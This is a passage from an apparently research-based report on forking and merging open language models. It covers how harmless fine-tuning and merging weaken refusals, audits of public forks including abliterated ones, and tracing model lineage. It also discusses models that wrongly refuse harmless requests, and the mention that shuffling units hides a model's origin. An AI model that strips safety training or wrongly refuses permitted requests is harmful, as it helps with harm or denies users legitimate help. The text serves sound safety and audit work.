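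The same method can fail badly between versions that are further apart. Lin and colleagues took five versions of the open model OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points in its original training, and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples. The final version scored 65.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the change fine-tuning had made to the version just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning the final version directly (75.5). Adding the change from the earliest version instead lowered the score to 19.6.

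The researchers repaired that failure by fine-tuning the damaged model on the maths examples. It then reached 78.6, higher than the final version reached after the same training without the old change. A group that still has its data could therefore use an old change as a starting point for fine-tuning, even if the change does harm by itself. A group that has kept only the weights can't make this repair, and it can't tell from the version numbers whether two releases are close enough.

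### Skills and complaints

Nearly all these experiments use tasks with a known right answer, such as maths problems, programming and multiple-choice exams. The Turkish results show that a model can answer more questions in Turkish, but not whether it treats Turkish speakers with respect. Lee and colleagues point out that they did not measure safety behaviour and that a merged model needs separate tests for it. Experiments that merge models trained to be helpful, honest or harmless come closer to measuring behaviour, but a community may object to the developer's idea of harmless.

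The one with corrected factual answers is the closest of these experiments to the dialect speakers' case, because each adapter replaced an answer the base model had got wrong. But nobody was trying to keep the wrong answers, whereas an upstream team may want to keep its judgement of the dialect.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could merge a fork that a community already uses with the upstream team's latest version, then give all three models posts that neither side had trained on, including real insults and friendly greetings. They could use the retention formula to measure how much of the fix survived, and use the insults to check whether the fix had made the models worse at handling real abuse.

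## What forks and merges do to safety training

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and merging can pass this weakness to the upstream model. A fork may lose none of its refusals or most of them, so a maintainer can't estimate the loss from a description of the fork. A single safety score can also mislead, because a fork that has stopped refusing harmless requests may look less safe than it is.

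### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ordinary data with no harmful examples, and the models became more willing to help with harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023).

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect depends on the model and the data. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models with LoRA on up to five harmless datasets, then recorded how often each model refused harmful requests from seven sets of test prompts. The table gives the average refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

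| | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | | |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | | |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate to 13.6 percent but hardly affected Qwen's, so testing only Qwen would have made the code data look safe. Results also varied by test set. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5 percent of the harmful prompts in one set and 22.1 percent in another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

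Maths did the least damage here, but other researchers got worse results from the same set of school maths problems. When Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it, the share of unsafe answers on one test rose from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 67 percent of malicious prompts after the same kind of training. Peng and colleagues don't report a figure from before training, and the three teams used different tests. How hard each team trained its models probably explains some of the gap. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, increasing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, raised the share of unsafe answers from 53 to 80 percent.

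In the experiment closest to what the dialect speakers did, Peng and colleagues also trained four models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Afterwards, the models gave unsafe answers to 33 to 66 percent of malicious prompts. Labelling posts as friendly or insulting is a similar task, and few people training a model to do it would think to check whether the model still refuses to help with a crime.

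General safety tests can miss the harm that matters most to a particular group. Seth and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only 4 points, but it refused none of the prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules. In 96 percent of its responses, it cited a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, to justify its decision.

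### Why harmless data has this effect

Researchers agree more about the effect than its cause. According to one account, safety training changes only a few directions, or combinations of weights, in a model, and ordinary fine-tuning overwrites them. Seth and colleagues cite evidence for this, including a direction in a model's hidden states that is associated with refusing and degrades as safety is lost. But they also cite research that found no clean separation between the changes that make a model safe and those that make it capable. If that research is right, a group can't protect safety training just by keeping its own changes out of a few directions.

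A related idea is that safety training is shallow and acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. A model that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse, so a small change in how it starts could turn a refusal into an answer.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuned models forget their safety training or learn new habits from the fine-tuning data. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, suggested a way to find out. If fine-tuning makes a model forget, its toxicity should return to its level after pretraining, before developers instruction-tuned it to follow requests and decline harmful ones. If the model is learning from the data, different models should end up with similar toxicity after fine-tuning on the same data.

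Hawkins and colleagues left this test to future work, but some of their results bear on it. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 general instructions and answers. The models' rates of toxic output ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 percent before fine-tuning and from 5.8 to 8.8 percent afterwards. That convergence fits the second explanation, as does the result for Google's Gemma 2B, which went from 1.1 to 8.8 percent even though the rate for its pretrained version was only 5.0 percent. The evidence is weak, though, because the other three pretrained models they tested had rates of 6.6 to 9.2 percent, where the two explanations predict fairly similar results.

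Peng and colleagues divide the damage into two parts. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by its weights *W*, then fine-tuning changes the result by approximately

*W*₀Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*₀,

where *W*₀ and *h*₀ are the original values and Δ marks a change. The first term comes from a change in what reaches the layer and the second from a change in the layer itself. They argue that a defence must limit both, because a layer with unchanged weights can still produce a harmful result from a changed input.

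These two sources are less independent than the paper claims. For the same prompt, a layer's input can change only if an earlier layer's weights have changed, so a method that kept all the weights fixed would also fix every input. The paper's argument does apply to methods that protect only some layers, or that allow small changes which add up across many layers.

Their own method limits both kinds of change during fine-tuning by preserving the model's internal responses to a chosen set of harmful prompts. For Llama 3 8B, it cut the average unsafe share over three tasks from 66.0 to 9.8 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks. The method could suit the dialect speakers, who could choose prompts they agree are harmful and leave out the harmless ones that the upstream model wrongly refuses.

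### How merging passes the loss on

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods could transfer unsafe behaviour along with the skills a maintainer wanted. It proposed treating safety as another skill, by including safety examples in the data used to decide how much of each model to keep.

Even a merge that looks like a clear improvement can lose much of a model's safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. The table shows results for different mixtures, and higher scores are better on both tests.

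| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Gemma 3 12B, toxicity test | Gemma 3 12B, following instructions | Qwen2.5 7B, toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |

When Gemma was moved a tenth of the way back towards its pretrained version, it lost less than a point on following instructions but 28 points on the toxicity test. Its accuracy on difficult exam questions rose from 39.8 to 41.4 percent. A maintainer who checked only instruction following and exam accuracy would probably have accepted this merge.

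The toxicity scores need some caution because Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 at every mixture from 0 to 50 percent. Results that flat may mean the models were giving much the same answer to every question. Scores on a separate test of hazardous knowledge varied by no more than a few points across the mixtures.

Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, since all nine Qwen mixtures scored between 1 and 2.5 points below pretrained Qwen on the toxicity test, though the gap is small enough to be noise. The comparison is also of little use to an upstream team, because the merge would replace its instruction-tuned model, not the pretrained one.

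A community may build its fork from a pretrained version of the model, perhaps because there is less behaviour to undo. The fork then lacks the upstream model's safety training. Averaging the two models' weights would halve the community's change and also move the upstream model halfway back to its pretrained state.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for maintainers who can choose between a group's data and its weights. The paper tests two ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. One trains a single copy on a mixture of data for all three aims, and the other trains separate copies on different parts of the data and merges them. The table compares the data mixture with the merge that had the best overall results. Higher is again better, and a high false-refusal score means that a model rarely refuses harmless requests.

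| | Llama 3 8B, safety | Llama 3 8B, false refusals | Mistral 7B, safety | Mistral 7B, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues average the two scores into a single harmlessness score, which improved by 35 percent for the Llama merge. All of the gain came from fewer false refusals, while the safety score fell slightly. The data mixture improved both scores, though it reduced false refusals less. With Mistral, the merge did better than the data mixture on both scores. Merging therefore doesn't always trade safety for fewer refusals, but when it does, the average alone doesn't show it.

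Yang and colleagues designed the best merging method and trained every copy themselves. Some of their aims conflicted, since training for honesty and training for harmlessness weakened each other. But a maintainer who receives a behavioural fork may face a more direct conflict, between two opposed views of what the model should refuse.

### Merges designed to preserve safety

Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE to restore safety after fine-tuning by changing only the layers that seem to need it. It has four steps:

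1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter for the task, and train a second, "safe" adapter on harmful prompts paired with safe responses.
2. In each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's. The difference, *V*, stands for what safety training changed.
3. Score the task adapter's change to that layer, Δ*W*, by computing ρ = cos(Δ*W*, *C*Δ*W*), where *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖. The score is low if most of the change lies outside the directions in *V*.
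4. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the layer's change with αΔ*W* + (1 − α)Δ*W*ₛ, where Δ*W*ₛ is the safe adapter's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

With α = 0.7, for example, a layer that fails the test keeps 70 percent of the task adapter's change and gains 30 percent of the safe adapter's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on school maths. The last two columns give the share of unsafe answers on two tests.

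| | Maths accuracy | Unsafe, DirectHarm | Unsafe, HexPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples | 77.4% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 6.3% |

SafeMERGE kept all of the improvement in maths and gave fewer unsafe answers than the original model. It did slightly worse with Llama 2, where it cut unsafe answers on DirectHarm from 27.8 to 7.5 percent, still above the original model's 5.0 percent.

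By its formula, the test in step 3 can catch changes that point away from the safety direction but not changes that point against it, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both. Reversing the sign of every number in Δ*W* also reverses *C*Δ*W*, so the angle between them stays the same. A change that undid safety training would therefore get the same score as one that strengthened it. The method may still work well in practice because most harmful drift lies outside *V*, or because the safe adapter helps wherever it is added.

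The dialect speakers have another reason to be careful, because *V* contains everything that instruction tuning changed, including any false refusals it taught the model. If their fix fails the test in some layers, SafeMERGE will weaken it there and add an adapter trained only to respond safely to harmful prompts. The main results don't measure false refusals, so SafeMERGE's low shares of unsafe responses could partly reflect a model that refuses too much.

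A simpler option is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. In the table above, this removed nearly all of the damage and lowered the maths score by less than a point. Other tests went less well. When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 2 on medical questions, adding safety examples only reduced unsafe answers on DirectHarm from 12.5 to 12.2 percent. When Peng and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, maths accuracy fell from 75.9 to 29.4 percent. Both teams were comparing it with their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

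Seth and colleagues compared many defences under the same conditions. Several that intervene during fine-tuning barely improved on having no defence and did not transfer between model families. These included AsFT, the strongest rival in most of Peng and colleagues' tests. A group choosing a defence should therefore test it on its own model. It should also test the model's abilities, because one repair method in the comparison reduced maths accuracy to zero.

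### What audits of public forks have found

The experiments above use forks that researchers made themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared forks that other people had published on Hugging Face, seven of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B, with the upstream instruction-tuned models. The table shows the difference between each fork's scores and its upstream model's in percentage points, where negative numbers mean the fork did worse. The first score measures how well a model avoids helping with harmful requests, and the second measures how well it avoids refusing harmless ones.

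| Fork | Upstream | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | −18.6 |
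| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report that the Llama forks lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but they count the pretrained Llama model as a fork. The seven actual forks lost an average of 3.1 points, and without the worst one the average loss is just over 1 point. The Qwen forks' average safety score did not fall, because one large gain offset one large loss. Both groups lost more in general knowledge and reasoning than in safety, about 9 points on average.

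These averages are weak evidence about public forks in general, because Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand. They started with about 2,700 models derived from four upstream models, favoured those with good documentation, and picked a varied set. They deliberately included some unsafe variants, such as models trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals. Even for these variants, the loss of safety was hard to predict from the description. The fork called Abliterated, after a technique for removing refusals, lost less than 2 points of safety.

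Hawkins and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they tested two popular community forks of each of six small models. An "uncensored" fork of Llama 2 produced toxic text for 10.0 percent of prompts, compared with 6.3 percent for its parent. An abliterated fork of Gemma 2 did so for 0.8 percent, close to its parent's 0.6 percent.

They also tested two forks of Llama 3.1 8B that developers had made, one for German speakers and one for Chinese speakers. On 1,000 prompts chosen for severe toxicity, the parent model gave toxic output 7.2 percent of the time, the German fork 5.7 percent and the Chinese fork 10.2 percent. Over all 2,400 prompts, neither fork differed credibly from its parent. The prompts were in English, so the results don't show how either fork responds to people writing in German or Chinese.

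Neither audit used a random sample. Hawkins and colleagues chose forks by downloads and counted toxic text, while Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented forks and counted help with harmful requests. Both nevertheless found that a fork's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. None of the community forks in the 2024 study came with safety results from the forks' makers.

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the forks without retraining them. They compared the upstream model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, turned the difference into a small adapter, and loaded the same adapter onto every fork in the family. This raised the Llama forks' safety scores by an average of 8.5 points, more than they had lost, and had little effect on false refusals. The Qwen forks showed a sharper trade-off between safety and the other scores. An upstream team could supply such an adapter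 to every community that forks its model. But because the adapter comes from the upstream model's responses, a community would need to check that it doesn't bring back the behaviour they removed.

### When a repair looks like lost safety

Some safety tests count every refusal as a success. Suppose such a test contains 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that sound alarming. The upstream model refuses 76 of the harmful requests and 12 of the harmless ones. The dialect speakers' fork refuses the same 76 harmful requests but only 2 of the harmless ones.

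| | Upstream | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| All requests refused | 88% | 78% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 60% | 10% |

The fork scores 10 points lower for safety on the first measure, although it doesn't help with any additional harmful requests. A maintainer might reject the fork for doing what its makers intended. A model that refused every request would score 100 percent on the same measure.

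Seth and colleagues avoid this by leaving harmless prompts out of their refusal rate and reporting false refusals separately. They warn that the refusal rate alone can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses indiscriminately. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3 percent of harmful requests originally and 77.5 percent after maths training. Adding a safety task vector to repair the model raised the rate to 96.7 percent, well above the original, and only the false-refusal score could show whether the model was also refusing harmless requests more often.

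Scoring safety and false refusals separately changes how some of the forks in the audit look. Qwen3-1.7B-FC has the largest safety gain but also the largest increase in false refusals, so it may be refusing more of everything. The Llama fork code-instruct lost 3.1 points on safety and gained 12.6 on harmless requests. Averaging the two scores wouldn't show whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on which harmful requests the fork now answers and who the false refusals were hurting.

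Two scores also depend on someone sorting the prompts correctly. Annotators may mistake friendly greetings in the dialect for abuse, as Xu and colleagues found they often do with African American English. Those greetings would then be in the harmful set, and the fork would lose points for accepting them. The speakers and the maintainer would have to agree on the labels before comparing models, and could report any prompts they still disagree about as a third group.

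### Risks in contributed data

A maintainer who takes the speakers' posts instead of their weights avoids whatever their fine-tuning did to the fork's safety training. But the data can also be risky, because even a small amount of harmful material can have a large effect. When Peng and colleagues made 5 percent of the film-review data harmful, Llama 2's share of unsafe answers rose from 60 to 73 percent.

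Making half of the data harmful raised the share only to 82 percent, so more than half of that increase came from the first 5 percent. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of a small amount of bad data.

Screening out harmful material would remove only part of the risk. Harmless data, which a filter would let through, can also weaken refusals, as the code data did in Seth and colleagues' tests.

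Screening can also reject good data. A toxicity filter that misclassifies friendly greetings in the dialect would reject the examples its speakers most need the model to learn. The speakers' data must also include real insults, correctly labelled. The upstream team would need someone who knows the dialect to review what the filter flags. It would also need to test the model after training it on the data mixture planned for the release.

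## Tracing a fork's origin and changes

A maintainer who has a fork's weights can usually work out which family of models it belongs to, even if nobody has declared it. Finding the exact parent is harder, and no method of tracing descent reveals everything the fork's makers trained it on. The maintainer has to rely on the makers' own records for that, which are usually incomplete on public sites.

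### Family trees from declared parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Anyone who uploads a fork there can add a tag that names its parent and identifies the fork as a fine-tune, adapter, compressed copy or merge. The researchers used these tags to build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

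Each model in a tree has one parent, but a merged model has at least two, so merging turns the tree into a network. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of descent, and left them out when they measured how traits pass from parent to child. A maintainer needs to record them, because if the dialect speakers' fork and another group's fork both contain the same third model, combining the forks gives that model's changes extra weight. A record with one parent per fork would not show this.

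The tags are optional and nobody checks them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their heritage.

### Licences, languages and model cards

The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15 percent of 320,065 declared parent-child pairs. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of the changes ran the same way, from restrictive and commercial licences towards permissive ones, which allow almost any use, and copyleft ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. Some of these changes seem to break the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the Gemma agreement, yet when children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which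 contain none of Gemma's restrictions on use.

This matters less if the dialect speakers forked the upstream team's own model, because the team doesn't need permission to use its own weights. The risk comes from whatever else went into the fork. If the speakers started from another group's fork, or trained on posts they could use only for non-commercial purposes, a permissive label on their fork would not remove those terms. The speakers may have every right to choose a copyleft label, but an upstream team with a permissive licence might then have to change its own terms or ask the speakers for different ones.

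Licence terms also disappear between datasets and models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. Only 3.9 percent of datasets with share-alike terms, which are similar to copyleft, led to a model with the same kind of licence, compared with 20.7 percent of datasets with non-commercial terms. US courts decide case by case whether training on a dataset is fair use, so it is not settled when the dataset's licence binds the resulting model.

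Even a correct label may not be enough, because permissive licences require people to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 percent of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the licence text. Only 3.2 percent had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2 percent of the GitHub applications that used such models. The dialect speakers could avoid this fault in a few minutes by adding a licence file with their names in it.

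Base models tend to list many supported languages, while their descendants list only one or a few, usually English. These labels don't show how well a model handles a language, so a fork tagged as English-only may or may not have kept its parent's other languages. A maintainer should test those languages before merging the fork, because its makers may not have done so. A fork made for a dialect goes against the trend but may be hard to find, because Hugging Face records languages by two- or three-letter codes, and a dialect without its own code would appear under the standard language.

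About 67 percent of the models had a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, training data and limits. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, and around 30 percent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A community fork needs a fuller card. Software can fill in the training settings, but the maintainer also needs to know what the group objected to, who labelled the data and which behaviour the group meant to leave unchanged.

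### Inferring descent from the weights

When nobody has declared a fork's parent, its weights can still provide evidence. Horwitz and colleagues developed a method called MoTHer that uses two measurements. The first is the distance between two models' weights, which is small for close relatives because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Distance can't show which model came first, so the second measurement is kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far from the average:

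*k* = Σ E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])².

Here *w* is a weight, *μ* is the average weight in its layer, E is an average over the layer, and the sum runs over layers. The researchers found that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during specialised fine-tuning. Of two closely related fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. MoTHer then chooses links that keep the total distance low, with a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

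Horwitz and colleagues tested the method mainly on image models, in collections of 105 models from five families. It identified the right parent and direction for 94 to 100 percent of the models in collections that used one kind of fine-tuning. For a collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, they report 83 percent overall, although each of its five families scored 90 percent. On a five-generation tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79 percent. The researchers had to supply each model's training stage and the number of families. The method also allows only one parent per model, so it can't handle merges.

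MoTHer did much worse in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on ten pretrained image models with 12 descendants each. Its F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly rejecting a link, was 0.82 when the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, 0.09 when they differed in random seed, and zero when they differed in optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. If MoTHer proposed one parent for each of the 120 descendants, it got 98, 11 and none of them right, respectively.

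Its accuracy nevertheless stayed above 98 percent in every test. The grid of possible links between 130 models has 16,900 cells, and only 120 contain a real link. A program that proposed no links would be 99.3 percent accurate, so a maintainer should ask how a tracing tool's makers calculated its accuracy.

The families were easy to tell apart even when the parents were not. On average, the pretrained models were about eight times as far from one another as from their own descendants. A maintainer needs to establish the family first, because averaging weights usually requires a common ancestor. The maintainer still needs the exact parent to calculate the task vector, because subtracting the wrong parent's weights would add the difference between the two parents to the fork's change.

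### Testing whether two models are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for common ancestry based on the order of units within a layer, which is arbitrary but usually survives fine-tuning. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an ancestor, the first unit should pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If they started from separate random weights, the pairing should be random, and because layers have thousands of units, it would almost never produce that order by chance.

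The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs, with *p*-values too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. The test still worked on Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion words and word fragments. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

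The *p*-values are exact only if training treats all units in a layer alike. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the units after training, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that resists this and also works on models with different architectures. It doesn't give exact *p*-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a valid test. Neither test shows which model came first.

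*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test for a single pair of models that also separates true descendants from distilled models, which developers train from scratch to imitate another model's outputs. The test correctly classified ten public models with Llama 2's architecture, three as related and seven as unrelated. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) can compare models with different sizes and vocabularies, and found several on Hugging Face whose declared parents may be wrong. Comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would cost about $30, excluding download time, so a hosting site could afford to check its models' declared parents. Neither method shows which of two related models descends from the other.

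These tools can also give conflicting results. Llama 3.2 1B is a cut-down version of Llama 3.1 8B that then went through long distillation. Ritch measured a distance of 1.565 between them, which is close to the maximum of about 1.571 and no different from the distance between unrelated models. But Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model the smaller one came from.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) examines merged models by reading a small sample of weights from the same positions in every model. A plain average combines models in the same proportions at every position, so the sample can reveal those proportions. In the earlier example with three weights, fork A changed the first weight by 0.4 and the third by 0.3, while fork B changed the first by −0.2 and left the third unchanged. Their average changed the first by 0.1 and the third by 0.15, and only an equal mixture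 of A and B gives those numbers.

The approach relies on merging methods being nearly linear within each block of weights. In the same example, TIES returned a model identical to fork A, so no sample could have revealed that B was a parent. Thirteen of the models Bin Adil and Aamir tested had a parent among the eight candidates, and they identified it correctly for all 13.

### Reconstructing a tree from outputs

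Sometimes a fork is available only through a service, so outsiders can't compare its weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use only the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and a model's descendants inherit much of the rise. If one model is another's parent, the child should therefore have improved on only one task, the one its makers used for the last round of training. The score for a possible parent is

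largest rise − max(second-largest rise, largest fall),

with each rise or fall measured in average log-probability across a task's examples. Suppose someone trains a base model on maths and then trains the result on translation. Compared with the maths model, the translation model might show a rise of 0.5 on translation and none on maths, for a score of 0.5. Compared with the base model, it might show rises of 0.5 and 0.8, for a score of 0.3. The method would correctly prefer the maths model as the parent.

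Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It found the right parent for 74 percent of the models when given the actual training examples, but only 56 percent when given new examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would find 13 to 17 percent. For trees descended from Llama 3.1 8B, the method found only 23 percent with new examples, which is worse than calling every model a child of the base model (33 percent).

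The researchers also assumed that the tester knows the base model and every task anyone trained on, that no ancestor is missing, and that there are no merges. A public site rarely meets these conditions, because people delete forks or never publish them. When the true parent is missing, the method wrongly picks one of the available models. A maintainer who has the weights should compare those instead. In the same trees, comparing weights found every link, and knowing the base model is enough to determine each link's direction.

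*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. The user chooses how often the set should contain all the true ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors and the target was 95 percent, the sets contained both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. This method can't identify an ancestor outside the list of candidates either.

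### What ancestry leaves out

A fork's origin does not show what it learned. In Ritch's tests, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model 0.018 from the original, and compressing a model to 8 bits per weight moved it 0.020. Distance alone therefore can't distinguish a community's fix from ordinary compression. A small distance also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, since 8-bit compression brought back refusals that Perplexity had removed from R1 1776.

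Related models can also behave less alike than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-word predictions and found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the original Llama did, although the original Llama shares no weights with Llama 2.

Ogawa and colleagues' measurements come closer to showing what a fork learned, because they test for particular data. A maintainer who had the dialect speakers' posts could check whether the fork assigns them a higher probability than its parent does. In experiments using the actual training examples, the direction of this difference correctly showed whether a model had been trained on a task in 86 percent of cases. But the maintainer can test only for data they already have, so they would miss a few harmful examples that the speakers had included by accident and not sent.

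Declared training data would help trace a fork's changes, but few models have it. Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit started with about 152,000 models and could link only 26 percent to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed by a model's ancestors. The annotators' instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) set a stricter standard that would suit maintainers, counting only the data used to make the derived model. Under this standard, a fork whose card describes only its parent's data would not count as having disclosed its training data.

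Even a full list of the data would not predict behaviour, since the same examples can weaken one model's refusals and hardly affect another's.

### Separate histories for code and weights

Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4 percent of families, the two sites' activity overlapped little, and often continued on one after it had stopped on the other. Changes on GitHub took about 16 days on average to show up on Hugging Face, and some fixes never reached the other site. The researchers matched changes by timing and type and did not trace individual fixes, so the real delay may be longer.

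One Indonesian language model had no activity on Hugging Face between 23 June and 22 September 2020. During that time, its developers added a training script on GitHub, corrected model names and changed the base model in the code. Only some of these updates later reached Hugging Face. A maintainer who relied on the latest code could be wrong about how the published weights were made, even about which model they were built from. Ajibode and colleagues recommend linking each set of weights to the exact version of the code that produced it.

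### The record a reviewable merge would need

To review a fork, a maintainer needs its exact parent version, the data, the licences, and test results from before and after the change. Existing tools can supply much of this, but few forks come with all of it.

A Hugging Face tag names a fork's parent but not the parent's version. The speakers can add the version identifier from the site's history, or a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. A hash can confirm that the speakers and the maintainer have the same parent file. It can't show that two different models are related, because any change to a file changes its hash.

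MergeKit, a common tool for merging models, uses a recipe that lists the parent models, their proportions and the merge method. The recipes in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) list two parents by their public names but the third only as "SFT-v1", and don't specify versions.

An AI bill of materials records such facts in a standard file that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every file had all the required fields, but fields for limitations, safety risks and other facts specific to AI were often poorly filled in or empty. A file can therefore meet the standard and still leave out what a reviewer needs. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets and settings during training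 and signs the result so that any later change can be detected.

Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 audit includes a prototype called LicenseRec that checks whether two licences conflict. It could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts it found in software applications. It relies on the licences it is given, so its answer will be wrong if one is mislabelled.

| Needed for review | What tools can supply | What the fork's makers must add |
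|---|---|---|
| Exact parent version | Parent's name, version history, file hashes | The version they started from |
| Other models merged in | Merge recipe | Exact versions and public names |
| Training data | Signed list of datasets | Who wrote and labelled the posts, and where they disagreed |
| Licences | Labels and a conflict check | Licence text, notices and permission to use the posts |
| Tests before and after | Space for results on the model card | The group's own test, run on both parent and fork |

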